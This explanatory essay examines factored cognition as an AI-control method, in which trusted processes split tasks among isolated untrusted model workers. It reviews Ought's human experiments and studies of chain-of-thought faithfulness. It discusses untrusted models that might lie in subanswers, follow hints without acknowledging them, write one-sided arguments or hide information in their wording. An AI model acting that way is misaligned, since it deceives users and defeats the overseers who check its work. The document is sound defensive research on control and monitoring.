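# Factored cognition for AI control: limiting what untrusted models see

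## How splitting a task limits what an untrusted model sees

Factored cognition means solving a task by splitting it into small pieces, doing each without knowledge of the rest, and combining the results. AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can get useful work out of a capable model even if it is working against them. Some proposals combine the two by having a trusted person or system split the task and an untrusted model do the pieces, so that no single running copy of that model sees the whole task.

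An *untrusted model* here is one that is capable enough to be useful but whose intentions its users can't vouch for, even if it has never been caught misbehaving. Testing can reduce this doubt but not remove it, because a model that behaves well only while doing so serves its own aims could build the same long record of good answers as a model that shares its users' aims. A company could instead give the work to an older, weaker model or to its own staff, and probably should for many jobs. But it would then lose whatever the stronger model does better, and its competitors may be less careful.

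The obvious alternative to splitting a task is to have somebody trusted read everything the strong model produces, but this works only as long as the reader can tell good work from bad. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines chains of oversight, in which weaker systems help to oversee stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the overseen system was 400 Elo points above the baseline overseer, and the rate fell further as the gap grew. (In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with a 400-point lead should take about ten points in every eleven.) These are calculated examples and other assumptions would give other numbers, but it is hard to dispute that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap grows. Factored cognition tries to give the same weak checker something easier to check.

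### The proposal in outline

The task arrives at a *trusted process*, which is a person, a fixed program or a weaker model that the users rely on not to work against them. The *decomposer* splits the task into subtasks. In the control setting, it must be part of the trusted process because it sees the whole task. Each subtask goes to a *worker*, the person or model instance that carries it out.

A worker's *context* is everything it can read while working on its subtask, including the instructions, files and results of earlier steps. *Context isolation* means giving each worker a fresh context that holds only its own subtask. Workers do not write to one another directly. Anything one worker needs from another goes through the trusted process, which can check, trim or discard it. Finally, the trusted process assembles the workers' results into an answer to the whole task, a step called *recombination*.

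Parts of this approach are already common in engineering. Many coding tools use *subagents*, which are model instances that another instance launches to do one part of a job in their own context. In recursive language models, the model splits up its own input. Separate contexts help keep the work organized, but in both cases the model that splits the task can still access all of it.

People who propose the trusted version hope for three gains, one of which is that a worker has less information it could act on. A model with a firm's entire accounts in its context can work out whose money it is handling, how large the sums are and what its output is for, whereas one asked only to add forty numbers has very little information to plan with.

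Splitting a task also gives each worker less influence over the final answer, because its output is only one of several inputs. If the trusted process accepts only a number from a worker, the worker can get only that number wrong.

Splitting a task also makes the work easier to check. A small piece usually has a clearer standard of correctness than the whole, and some pieces are small enough to test completely. For example, a worker that converts dates from one format to another can be tested on every date in a century, about 36,500 of them. Where complete testing is impossible, the trusted process can give the same piece to three workers and take the majority answer. If each worker errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. That figure depends on independence, and three instances of one model may well misread the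 same smudged digit in the same way. Mistakes that workers make together are called *correlated errors*. Comparing the workers' answers does not reveal them, and splitting a task does not by itself prevent them.

Splitting a task also has three drawbacks. The most obvious is lower *usefulness*, meaning the share of tasks completed correctly, compared with one model that sees the whole task. People and models both do better work when they know what it is for. They can spot a figure that cannot be right or a request that contradicts another, which a worker with a narrow view often can't do.

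Splitting a task also adds *coordination overhead*, the extra text, computation, time and error that come from passing work between workers. Someone has to write out every subtask in full because the worker has no background on the task, and details can get lost at every handover. This overhead can be large. Ought (2018), the non-profit research organisation whose project gave factored cognition its name, found that reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces.

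The last difficulty, and perhaps the most awkward, is splitting the task well. The decomposer has to know in advance which parts depend on which and what each worker will need. For some tasks this is harder than doing the job. A bilingual speaker can easily translate a sentence, but writing instructions that would let a crowd translate it, with each member seeing two or three words, is a research problem. The difficulty is worse in the control setting, because the untrusted model was brought in for being more capable than anything trusted, yet the less capable, trusted party has to do the part that needs the most understanding.

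### Where the idea comes from

In July 2018 Ought said its project was to find out whether people could answer hard questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture". Ought wanted to scale up reasoning that people could endorse, and did not have hostile workers in mind. A machine-learning system that learns only from final answers may reach them by any method, and people may never see that method. If the thinking happens in small explicit steps, people can inspect each one.

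Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also experiences fifteen minutes. The person could answer more this way than alone. If every copy can also use 100 copies of its own, two levels of copies provide 10,100 assistants, none of whom has thought for more than fifteen minutes. The question is what such an organisation could do, and what it could not do however many levels it had.

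Each of those short stretches of thinking can serve as training data for machine learning. Ought planned to record what people did in narrow contexts, train a model to imitate them, and then apply the model repeatedly. Isolating participants was also meant to keep them from building up understanding that the record doesn't capture, since each one sees only a question and the answers to the subquestions they ask, and then moves on. By December 2018 Ought was emphasizing supervision, and described pieces small enough for people to supervise without knowing the big picture. A later tutorial by Ought contrasted systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise with systems that people supervise only by their final results.

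The thought experiment assumes that the copies are as capable *and as motivated* as the person they copy. Everyone in the tree is trying to help, and the open question is whether helpful people who each see only a small part of the task can together produce something clever. AI control uses the same tree but doesn't assume that every worker wants to help. Evidence from Ought's work on whether a task can still be done after it is split therefore applies fairly directly to control, but evidence that splitting restrains a worker who does not want to help has to come from somewhere else.

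Security organizations have long assumed that some insiders are unreliable, so they limit how many people know the details of a plan and could give them away. Under the military rule of need-to-know, a person receives secret information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank or clearance. At Oak Ridge, during the Manhattan Project, most of the staff who separated uranium did not know what it was for.

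Computer security has a related rule, least privilege, under which every program and user should run with the fewest privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among the design principles for systems that many people share, and uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a gate agent may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it will go to a manager, not because it suspects the agents of anything. Saltzer and Schroeder remark that the biggest complication in securing a shared computer is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. An untrusted model is in much the same position, since it is supposed to be in the system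 and most of what it does is wanted.

### An invoice in four pieces

Suppose a German company wants a program that pays its suppliers' invoices, and wants an untrusted model to do the work. The decomposer splits the job into reading, currency conversion, totals and formatting, and gives each piece to a separate worker. Nobody needs a language model to add up figures, but a simple example makes it easy to follow what each worker sees.

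| Worker | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One scanned invoice, and an instruction to list the charges and the currency | The company's accounts, other invoices, what happens to the list |
| Currency conversion | Amounts with currency codes, and the day's exchange rates | The supplier, the goods, whether anyone is paying or being paid |
| Totals | A list of numbers | The currency, the invoice, what the numbers measure |
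| Formatting | One total, a reference number and an empty payment form | The separate charges and how the total came about |

A fixed program in the trusted process looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's own records and sends the money. No worker can choose who gets paid, because the program never takes an account number from a worker's output.

Suppose a Japanese supplier sends an invoice with two items, at 100,000 and 50,000 yen, and a shipping charge of 9,000 yen, when a yen is worth 0.006 euros. The decomposer's rule sends "items" to the conversion worker, but whoever wrote the rule did not think about shipping, so the 9,000 goes straight to the totals worker. The conversion worker returns 600 and 300. The totals worker receives 600, 300 and 9,000, adds them correctly and returns 9,900, when the right total is 954 euros.

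Neither worker made a mistake. If the trusted process checks each piece against its own instructions, both pass, and the company overpays by nearly 9,000 euros. The error comes from how the task was split, and the totals worker could not catch it because it didn't know the currency. A single model reading the whole invoice might also have made the error, but it would have seen the yen sign. In this case, the sum is absurd enough for an accountant to notice. With charges of 1,000, 500 and 90 dollars, at 0.92 euros to the dollar, the same gap in the rule produces an overpayment of 7.20 euros, which could go unnoticed for years.

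There are two ways to fix this. The decomposer can attach a currency code to every number and instruct the totals worker to reject a list that mixes currencies. This adds a few characters per number and reveals to the worker that the numbers are amounts of money. That disclosure is harmless here, but similar disclosures may not be in harder jobs, because the details a worker needs to detect an error often also reveal what the work is for. The other fix is to give the totals worker no extra information and add a check at recombination, such as comparing the result with the total printed on the invoice, converted separately. The worker sees no more than before, but someone on the trusted side has to think of the check, and it works only when there is an independent figure to compare with the whole answer.

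### Short, uninformative, unprivileged

A worker can have a short context, a context that hides the purpose of the work, and few permissions. These three properties protect against different things, and each can occur without the others. Descriptions of such systems tend to conflate them, and they often do occur together, as in the totals worker above.

A short context can reveal more about a task than a long one. The ten-word instruction "Pay the Osaka supplier 954 euros from the main account" makes the task clear, while a worker asked to sort 50,000 unlabelled numbers may learn almost nothing about their purpose. Keeping contexts short mainly helps reviewers, who have less to read.

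A worker's permissions are separate from what it sees. A worker could read every invoice and bank statement the company has and still be able to do nothing except return a paragraph of text for a person to review. Saltzer and Schroeder call something close to this *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Conversely, a worker that has the password to the payment system and is told to "run job 7" could do a great deal of damage, by accident or on purpose, without knowing what job 7 is, so hiding a job's purpose does not remove the need to restrict the worker's access.

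The three also differ in how well anyone can verify them. One can count the words in a context, and one can rely on a list of a worker's permissions if the system enforces them properly. It is harder to verify that a context hides its purpose, because that depends on what the reader can infer, and a capable model may infer a lot. Saltzer and Schroeder mention traffic analysis, in which an intruder who sees only the pattern of use can still work out some of the content. Similarly, nobody has told the formatting worker in the invoice example that it is helping to pay a supplier, but a reasonably capable model would guess this from the empty payment form in its context.

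## People solving problems in pieces

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested how well programmers could solve a problem in short shifts. Ben Goldhaber led the experiment, called Relay, with help from Owain Evans. The first player worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. Each new player then took over for ten minutes, knowing about the earlier work only from the notes and code that previous players had left, until someone computed the right answer, which the website can check.

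One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. By December, Ought had counted 98 sign-ups and 281 shifts on 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours of work. The players had solved four of the 40 problems.

The players solved only one in ten problems, but they spread their effort thinly. The average problem got seven shifts, or 70 minutes, and 15 problems got fewer than five shifts, which might not have been enough even for one person working without interruption. Near misses also counted as failures, including an answer that, after 13 shifts, was wrong only in the eighth decimal place. The relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, but nobody measured the difference by giving the same problems to comparable people working alone. Ought also pointed out that some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it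 is hard to blame the failures on splitting the work.

### What got lost between shifts

Players spent much of a shift reading. One described opening ten pages of notes on everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step, and sometimes the ten minutes ran out before the player had finished reading. Half-formed ideas are especially hard to hand over, because someone just beginning to see why an approach might work can rarely explain it in the last minute of a shift. Players also repeated work that others had abandoned. Some started to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that later players would know what to skip, and on at least one problem players spent several shifts tidying up.

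Bugs were more likely than ideas to persist from one player to the next. In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours trying to count the numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. A program for this has to record which digits it has already used, but one line failed to record the first digit, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find such a bug, a player has to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that.

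Other steps could be done without seeing the whole problem. One puzzle about prime numbers required a fast primality test, which is code that decides whether a number is prime. A competent programmer can write one in ten minutes without knowing what it is for, and check it against a list of known primes.

Players solved another puzzle in just three shifts. The task was to count the attendance records over 30 days that would win a pupil a prize. Each day the pupil is on time, late or absent, and being late twice or absent three days running forfeits the prize. There are about 200 trillion possible records, but a program can count the winning ones day by day by tracking only two things, whether the pupil has been late and how many days in a row they have just missed. That makes six cases, and a player who receives a list of them can continue without knowing how anyone came up with it.

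Somebody still had to think of it, and that person needed to see the whole problem. People seem to do much better when this work is done before they start. The research summary *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) describes a controlled experiment in which 28 developers worked either on ordinary programming tasks or on *microtasks*, such as adding one behaviour to one function. The developers with microtasks started and delivered sooner, and to the researcher's surprise they also wrote better code and were individually more productive. In a later study with the telecommunications company NTT, developers built and tested a project of 8,000 lines this way, although they needed time to get used to the method. The researcher was testing their own method, so these results are best treated as preliminary. Still, they fit what happened in Relay, where players had to find the pieces and solve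 them at the same time.

### Judging one step of an argument

Relay restricted players' time rather than their information. Every player could open the original puzzle and all the notes but didn't have time to take them in. Ought came to think that short time limits made people frantic and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would work better. Limiting text is also closer to the control proposal, which restricts what untrusted models see.

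Ought (2020) took this approach in an experiment on checking arguments. A staff member read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as the claim that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations to support each one. A second person who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument.

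The judges did not see the review. Each judgment covered one step of the argument. A judge estimated either how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each.

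People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. Under the scoring rule that best suited the data, judges who saw single steps accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 51% if they had rejected every claim. They rejected more than half of the true claims, but this may be tolerable in AI control, where accepting bad work is usually worse than redoing good work.

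The weak point is the scoring rule. At least four judges rated each step from 0 to 100%, and their ratings differed widely. Ought therefore had to decide which rating should count and how high it had to be, and it chose both after seeing the data. Other choices gave much worse results:

| Rating that decided each step | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All verdicts correct |
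|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (nearly the lowest) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. The first row has the best result because its rule gives every judge something close to a veto. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating. The veto helped because the judges were generally too trusting, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for false claims.

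Ought also looked at nine false claims that got through under a rule like the one in the second row. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge could reasonably infer from the text on the screen that they were teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had finished college. The person arguing against the claim could not get this across, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotations no longer than 200 characters and the relevant remarks were scattered through the review.

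Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, leaving nothing short to quote. Plain mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections.

Splitting the arguments further did not clearly help. Ought also tried a version without subclaims, in which judges went straight from the quotations to the main claim, and 65% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 69% with subclaims. With so few arguments, that difference could easily be chance. Proponents of factored cognition hope that deeper trees will let people with a narrow view handle larger questions, but this experiment was too small and its trees too shallow to test that.

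The roles in this experiment were also the reverse of those in AI control, since the person making the case had read the whole review and the people checking it saw only pieces. The results are therefore mainly evidence about how well people check small pieces of work.

### Can hard problems be split?

Everyone in this debate agrees that some work divides well, as assembly lines show, and that any computation can in principle be broken into tiny steps. They disagree about whether people can split *hard* problems without too much overhead. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the Relay result. A participant had told him that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one player would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single shift.

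Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary business. A business owner knows what a contract is supposed to achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who is also a lawyer will usually write a better contract than the two of them together. In his experience, the same goes for product designers who can program. Solving this problem would make a lot of money, and people have had centuries to try, but there is still no good general solution. Some engineers add that the parts of a design problem affect one another. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm, or to drop the specification that caused the problem because the customer never needed it, and noticing this takes someone who knows about the laser, the algorithm and the customer's needs.

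Defenders of factored cognition reply that Ought's groups were a weak test. The groups were small, had little practice and did everything by hand, whereas Ought had early on discussed much larger trees of subtasks, with machines doing part of the work. Ought had also deliberately picked difficult tasks, because success on those would have been the most useful. Before anybody had played, one defender guessed that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than a single person on one of the harder puzzles, and saw no reason to give up on factored cognition when the relay went badly.

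They also think copies of a model would make a better organisation than people. A company has to teach its way of working to every new employee, but once someone works out a good procedure for one model, every copy can use it. Wentworth accepts this point, and says that if so much depends on it, someone should test such procedures on people now. He is less convinced by the argument that copies would all want the same thing. He says most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that he saw plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal.

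Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument about people. The defenders are right that a failure they expected doesn't refute their view, but the view still has very little evidence in its favour. AI control needs much less than Ought did. Ought was looking for a general way to answer hard questions, and if every subquestion must be split, one that can't be split can spoil the whole answer. A company with an untrusted model can split the jobs that split easily and use other protections for the rest. It can't rescue a stuck job in the way Wentworth heard about, by letting one gifted worker ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone, because that worker would have to see the whole task.

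### From people to models

Several of Relay's difficulties may be specific to people. A model can read ten pages of notes in seconds. Copies of one model are equally skilled, and a developer can train it on far more short shifts than any volunteer would tolerate. A developer can also give a model a fresh context, which ensures that it hasn't seen other parts of an argument. Ought had to ask its human judges whether they had already seen another part of the same argument and discard their ratings if they had.

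Reading faster doesn't help, however, if nobody wrote down why an approach failed. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comparing long jobs for AI systems to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Relay works in almost the same way. Handing over all the notes causes problems for models too. Osmani points out that their performance gets worse as the context fills up, well before it is full.

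Such weaknesses can change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early when its context was running out, so engineers added context resets to the software around it. Anthropic uses this example to show that assumptions about a model's limits can go out of date as models improve. If these limits can change between two versions of Claude, results from human volunteers in 2018 are a poor guide to what models will find difficult.

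The experiment on arguments may carry over to models least well. Its best results depended on the most sceptical of seven or eight people, who read differently and had different ideas of what counts as evidence. Eight copies of one model would probably disagree much less. If all eight find the same false step convincing, none of them will veto it, even though their agreement would look like a fix for the brittleness Ought complained of.

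## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Anthropic, tested context isolation on a language model. The model answered the same questions using several methods, which varied how much of the original question it could see while it worked on the parts. The model is far weaker than current ones, so its scores are out of date, but the comparison between the methods is still informative.

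The researchers were concerned with whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, not with protection against a hostile model. Language models often write out their reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people hoped to check models by reading it. This works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Two earlier studies had cast doubt on whether it is. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answer often stayed the same after they cut its reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

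### Split, answer, recombine

One question in the experiment was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the isolated version, the model first read the question and the answer choices and wrote a list of subquestions. Its instructions said that someone who couldn't see the original problem would answer them, so each had to make sense on its own. In a subquestion about "the teacher", for example, the model had to specify which teacher. For the two bands, the model asked when The Shins formed and when Paramore formed.

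Each subquestion then went into a fresh context. One instance of the model received only the question about The Shins and answered 1996, while another received only the question about Paramore and answered 2004. Neither context revealed that the two bands were being compared. An instance that lacked the information it needed was supposed to reply "Unknown". Finally, the model received the original question again, along with the subquestions and their answers, and chose "yes".

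Some questions have to go through these steps in sequence. In one worked example from the instructions, the question is the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's scoring record. The subquestion about the wife depends on who the player is, so the first list of subquestions contains blanks. When a separate context returns "LeBron James", the model fills in his name and writes the subquestion about who his wife is. The model that splits the question therefore receives the answers as they arrive, as well as the original question.

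The researchers compared this with step-by-step reasoning, in which the model does everything in one context. They also tested an intermediate method, in which the model wrote subquestions and answered them in the same context, to separate the effect of asking subquestions from the effect of answering them in separate contexts. In the baseline, the model saw 14 worked examples and then answered without writing out any reasoning.

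### What isolation cost in accuracy

The model was built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and trained on human feedback to be helpful. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. Answering a HotpotQA question, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, requires combining several facts. StrategyQA questions also require several steps, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

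| Correct answers (%) | Examples only | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning added 6.3 points to the baseline. Asking subquestions in one context kept nearly all of that gain, while answering them in separate contexts kept 2.1 points, or about a third. Hiding the rest of the problem from the model answering each subquestion therefore lowered the score by about four points.

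Isolation beat the baseline mainly on the two sets whose questions combine several facts. On elementary science it did slightly worse than answering directly. With 300 questions per set, a gap of two or three points could be chance, but it would make sense for elementary science questions to gain little. One of them, about which of two blocks of unequal mass speeds up more under the same force, had hardly anything to split. The model's first subquestion was about Newton's second law, and its second nearly repeated the original question.

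Some of the model's failures resemble those of Ought's human volunteers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. It could then repeat the same subquestion without rewording it, and fail again. At other times the answers supported several choices, and the model picked one without explaining why.

One published example is a multiple-choice question about when you should watch out for vampires. The correct choice is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The model generated a subquestion about whether vampires exist *according to folklore*, and the answer was "no". It then generated subquestions about when they are active and whether the moon affects them, and included the answers in a final subquestion. The answer to that was "during a new moon", which wasn't among the choices, and the model chose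 "in dark places". The version that kept everything in one context also got this question wrong, so isolation doesn't fully explain the error.

These were quiz questions with a handful of pieces each, and isolation can cost much more in long agent tasks.

### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

Nobody can directly compare a model's actual reasoning with what it wrote, so the researchers used indirect tests. In the corruption test, they replaced one reasoning step with a mistake, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether its final answer changed. If a model reached its answer through the stated steps, a serious mistake in one of them should often change the answer. For example, the model had said that spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. When the researchers falsified the subanswer about whether spiders eat such pests, the final answer changed to "no".

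The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each step and makes the model answer immediately. A model that already gives its final answer after one step probably didn't need the later steps. The score is roughly the average share of shortened versions that led to a different answer, so a higher score means the model relied more on its reasoning.

They also ran two tests with misleading contexts. In one, the right answer to every worked example was choice A, which might lead the model to answer A regardless of the question. In the other, the user gave a wrong answer as their own belief and said they were curious what the model thought. The researchers checked samples of the reasoning and found practically no mention of either influence, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the misleading context affected the answer without appearing in the stated reasons.

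| Test | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers changed by a corrupted step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when all examples had answer A (points) | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The researchers report that misleading contexts lowered scores by 11.3 points with ordinary reasoning and 3.6 with isolation. These figures average the last two rows, which differ widely. The examples with answer A hardly affected any method that used written reasoning, and the researchers attribute the small gain under isolation to noise. Nearly all of the benefit of isolation comes from the test with the user's suggestion.

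In that test, when the question was split but the parts weren't isolated, the model followed the user's wrong suggestion more often than with ordinary reasoning. It also did so more often than when it answered directly after seeing the examples, where accuracy fell by 16.6 points. With the parts isolated, it followed the suggestion less often than with ordinary reasoning. Subtracting the losses from the accuracies above leaves about 65% for ordinary reasoning, 57% for subquestions in one context and 73% for isolated subquestions. Isolation lowered accuracy on questions without a misleading suggestion, but it prevented a larger loss on questions with one.

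The corruption test is weaker evidence for isolation. Most of the rise from 9.6% to 33.6% came from asking subquestions at all, and isolation added only the last five points. In the isolated version, the model was told in the final step that the subanswers had been carefully selected for accuracy and that it should "defer to them on all matters". It had no such instruction when it answered its subquestions in one context, so even those five points may just reflect the model following instructions.

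### Which steps still see the hint

To see why the user's suggestion had this result, suppose the user says they think The Shins did *not* form before Paramore. An instance that sees only the question about Paramore never reads this, so it has no reason to move the date. In a single context, the model reads the user's opinion before it writes down either date, and may settle on a date that fits. Similarly, if a question mentions somebody's ethnicity but the subquestions leave it out, it can't influence the answers to them.

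But the model reads the user's opinion both when it splits the question and when it recombines the answers. While splitting, it may write leading subquestions, leave out inconvenient ones or copy the opinion into them. While recombining, it may disregard answers that conflict with the opinion. These two steps presumably caused the 9.2-point loss that remained under isolation, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The model didn't always need the subanswers in the final step, since it could answer about 80% of the questions without written reasoning.

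A trusted process could close some of this gap by removing the user's opinion before any untrusted model reads the question, or by combining the subanswers itself. One line of code can compare 1996 with 2004, but a program would have more trouble deciding whether a list of facts about spiders is good news for eggplant farmers. Questions like that require trusting a model or a person with the full question and all the subanswers.

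A narrow context can also give a good result for the wrong reason. The researchers tested a model on 600 questions about philosophy, politics and language research in which users first described their own views. A model unaffected by those views should disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with ordinary reasoning and 14.7% with isolated subquestions. The researchers did not count this as better faithfulness, because the model openly reasoned about what the user would want to hear, so the influence was already visible. Isolation also probably helped only because the model's badly worded subquestions left out the user's views. For control, it may not matter why a worker lacks a piece of information, but a decomposer that drops details by accident will also drop some that the worker needs.

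### A misled model and a hostile one

The model in this experiment was misled by a hint and was not trying to deceive anyone. Isolation worked because the hint came with the question, so it could be kept out by controlling what each worker read. An untrusted model with its own aims would bring them into every fresh context. TruthfulQA offers a harmless comparison, because many of its questions test misconceptions that a model may have learned in training. Isolation did not keep those out, and accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary reasoning.

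A hostile worker that sees only a question about Paramore can still give a false date, and the experiment doesn't test whether limiting what the worker sees would make the lie less harmful.

The corruption test result is also less reassuring if a worker might lie. The researchers wanted the final answer to depend on the stated steps so that people could check them. But if falsifying one subanswer changes the result in a third of cases, a worker that lies can change it too, so this dependence is an advantage only if someone checks the subanswers. A single model that reads everything is better placed to notice that one step contradicts the rest. In one example with ordinary reasoning, the researchers inserted the claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves, and the model still concluded two steps later that nothing special happens. Ignoring the inserted claim counts against the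 model in a test of faithfulness, but it is what a company would want from software that has to cope with an unreliable part.

The same model also did all three steps. A trusted decomposer would probably be weaker, and if it wrote more subquestions that made no sense on their own, the loss would be larger than four points.

### Faithfulness in newer models

Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the answer suggested by a written hint in 10,276 cases. The share of each model's switches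 in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on this share.

In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, so the higher rates in the newer study don't necessarily show progress. More explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model probably explain the difference. The choice of judge matters at least as much. For the hint about the professor, a method that started by searching for telltale phrases counted 97.3% of the responses as acknowledging it. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9% of the same responses.

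These methods disagree partly because a model can mention a hint without using it, or use it without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its answer, without having relied on it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether an unmentioned hint might cause one glaring error or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Researchers can find where the hint influences the reasoning by restarting it from different points. If the bias builds up gradually, isolation should help, since each worker starts without the accumulated bias.

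By a looser standard, reasoning is nearly always faithful. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and counted their reasoning as faithful when the reasoning and the answer either both gave in to the user or both resisted. The two rates differed by only 1.39% on average. But this standard also counts reasoning as faithful when a model invents an argument for the user's mistake and then agrees with the user, which does seem to happen. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to give in, but when they do, they may support the user's view with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations.

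Reasoning models usually keep their reasoning separate from their final answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the model acknowledged using a hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint anywhere. A trusted process that collects only the workers' answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgments. It could also read each worker's reasoning, but passing that reasoning to other workers calls for caution because it may reveal much of what isolation was meant to hide.

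Results for the most advanced models are mixed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in its more powerful models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems less faithful than its predecessor in some situations. They distinguish three problems: a model may justify an answer it has already chosen, write text that helps it compute without showing what it computes, or hide information in its choice of words. No single test covers all three. The 2023 experiment included tests for the first two but not for hidden information, which OpenAI says it has not seen in Astra.

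Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured how long people take on tasks that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 the figure was just over three minutes, and for the best models it has doubled roughly every year. Someone who knows when two bands formed can compare the dates in seconds, so a current model could probably answer most of the 2023 questions on its own at the recombination step and ignore the subanswers. To repeat the experiment now, researchers would need harder questions, or subanswers containing facts the recombining model could not otherwise know.

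## A million-step puzzle solved by single-step workers

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a single task into 1,048,575 parts, far more than the handful Radhakrishnan and colleagues used for each question. Its system, MAKER, gave each part to separate instances of a small language model and finished without a mistake. Most of the team works at an AI lab run by Cognizant, an IT services company. They wanted models to carry out long jobs reliably, and they mention safety only when discussing what else the method might be good for.

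The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

Earlier in 2025, Apple researchers had used the puzzle to show how badly reasoning models cope with long tasks. The models usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Giving a model the algorithm doesn't fix this. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models received an explicit algorithm, and the labels on the disks were shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

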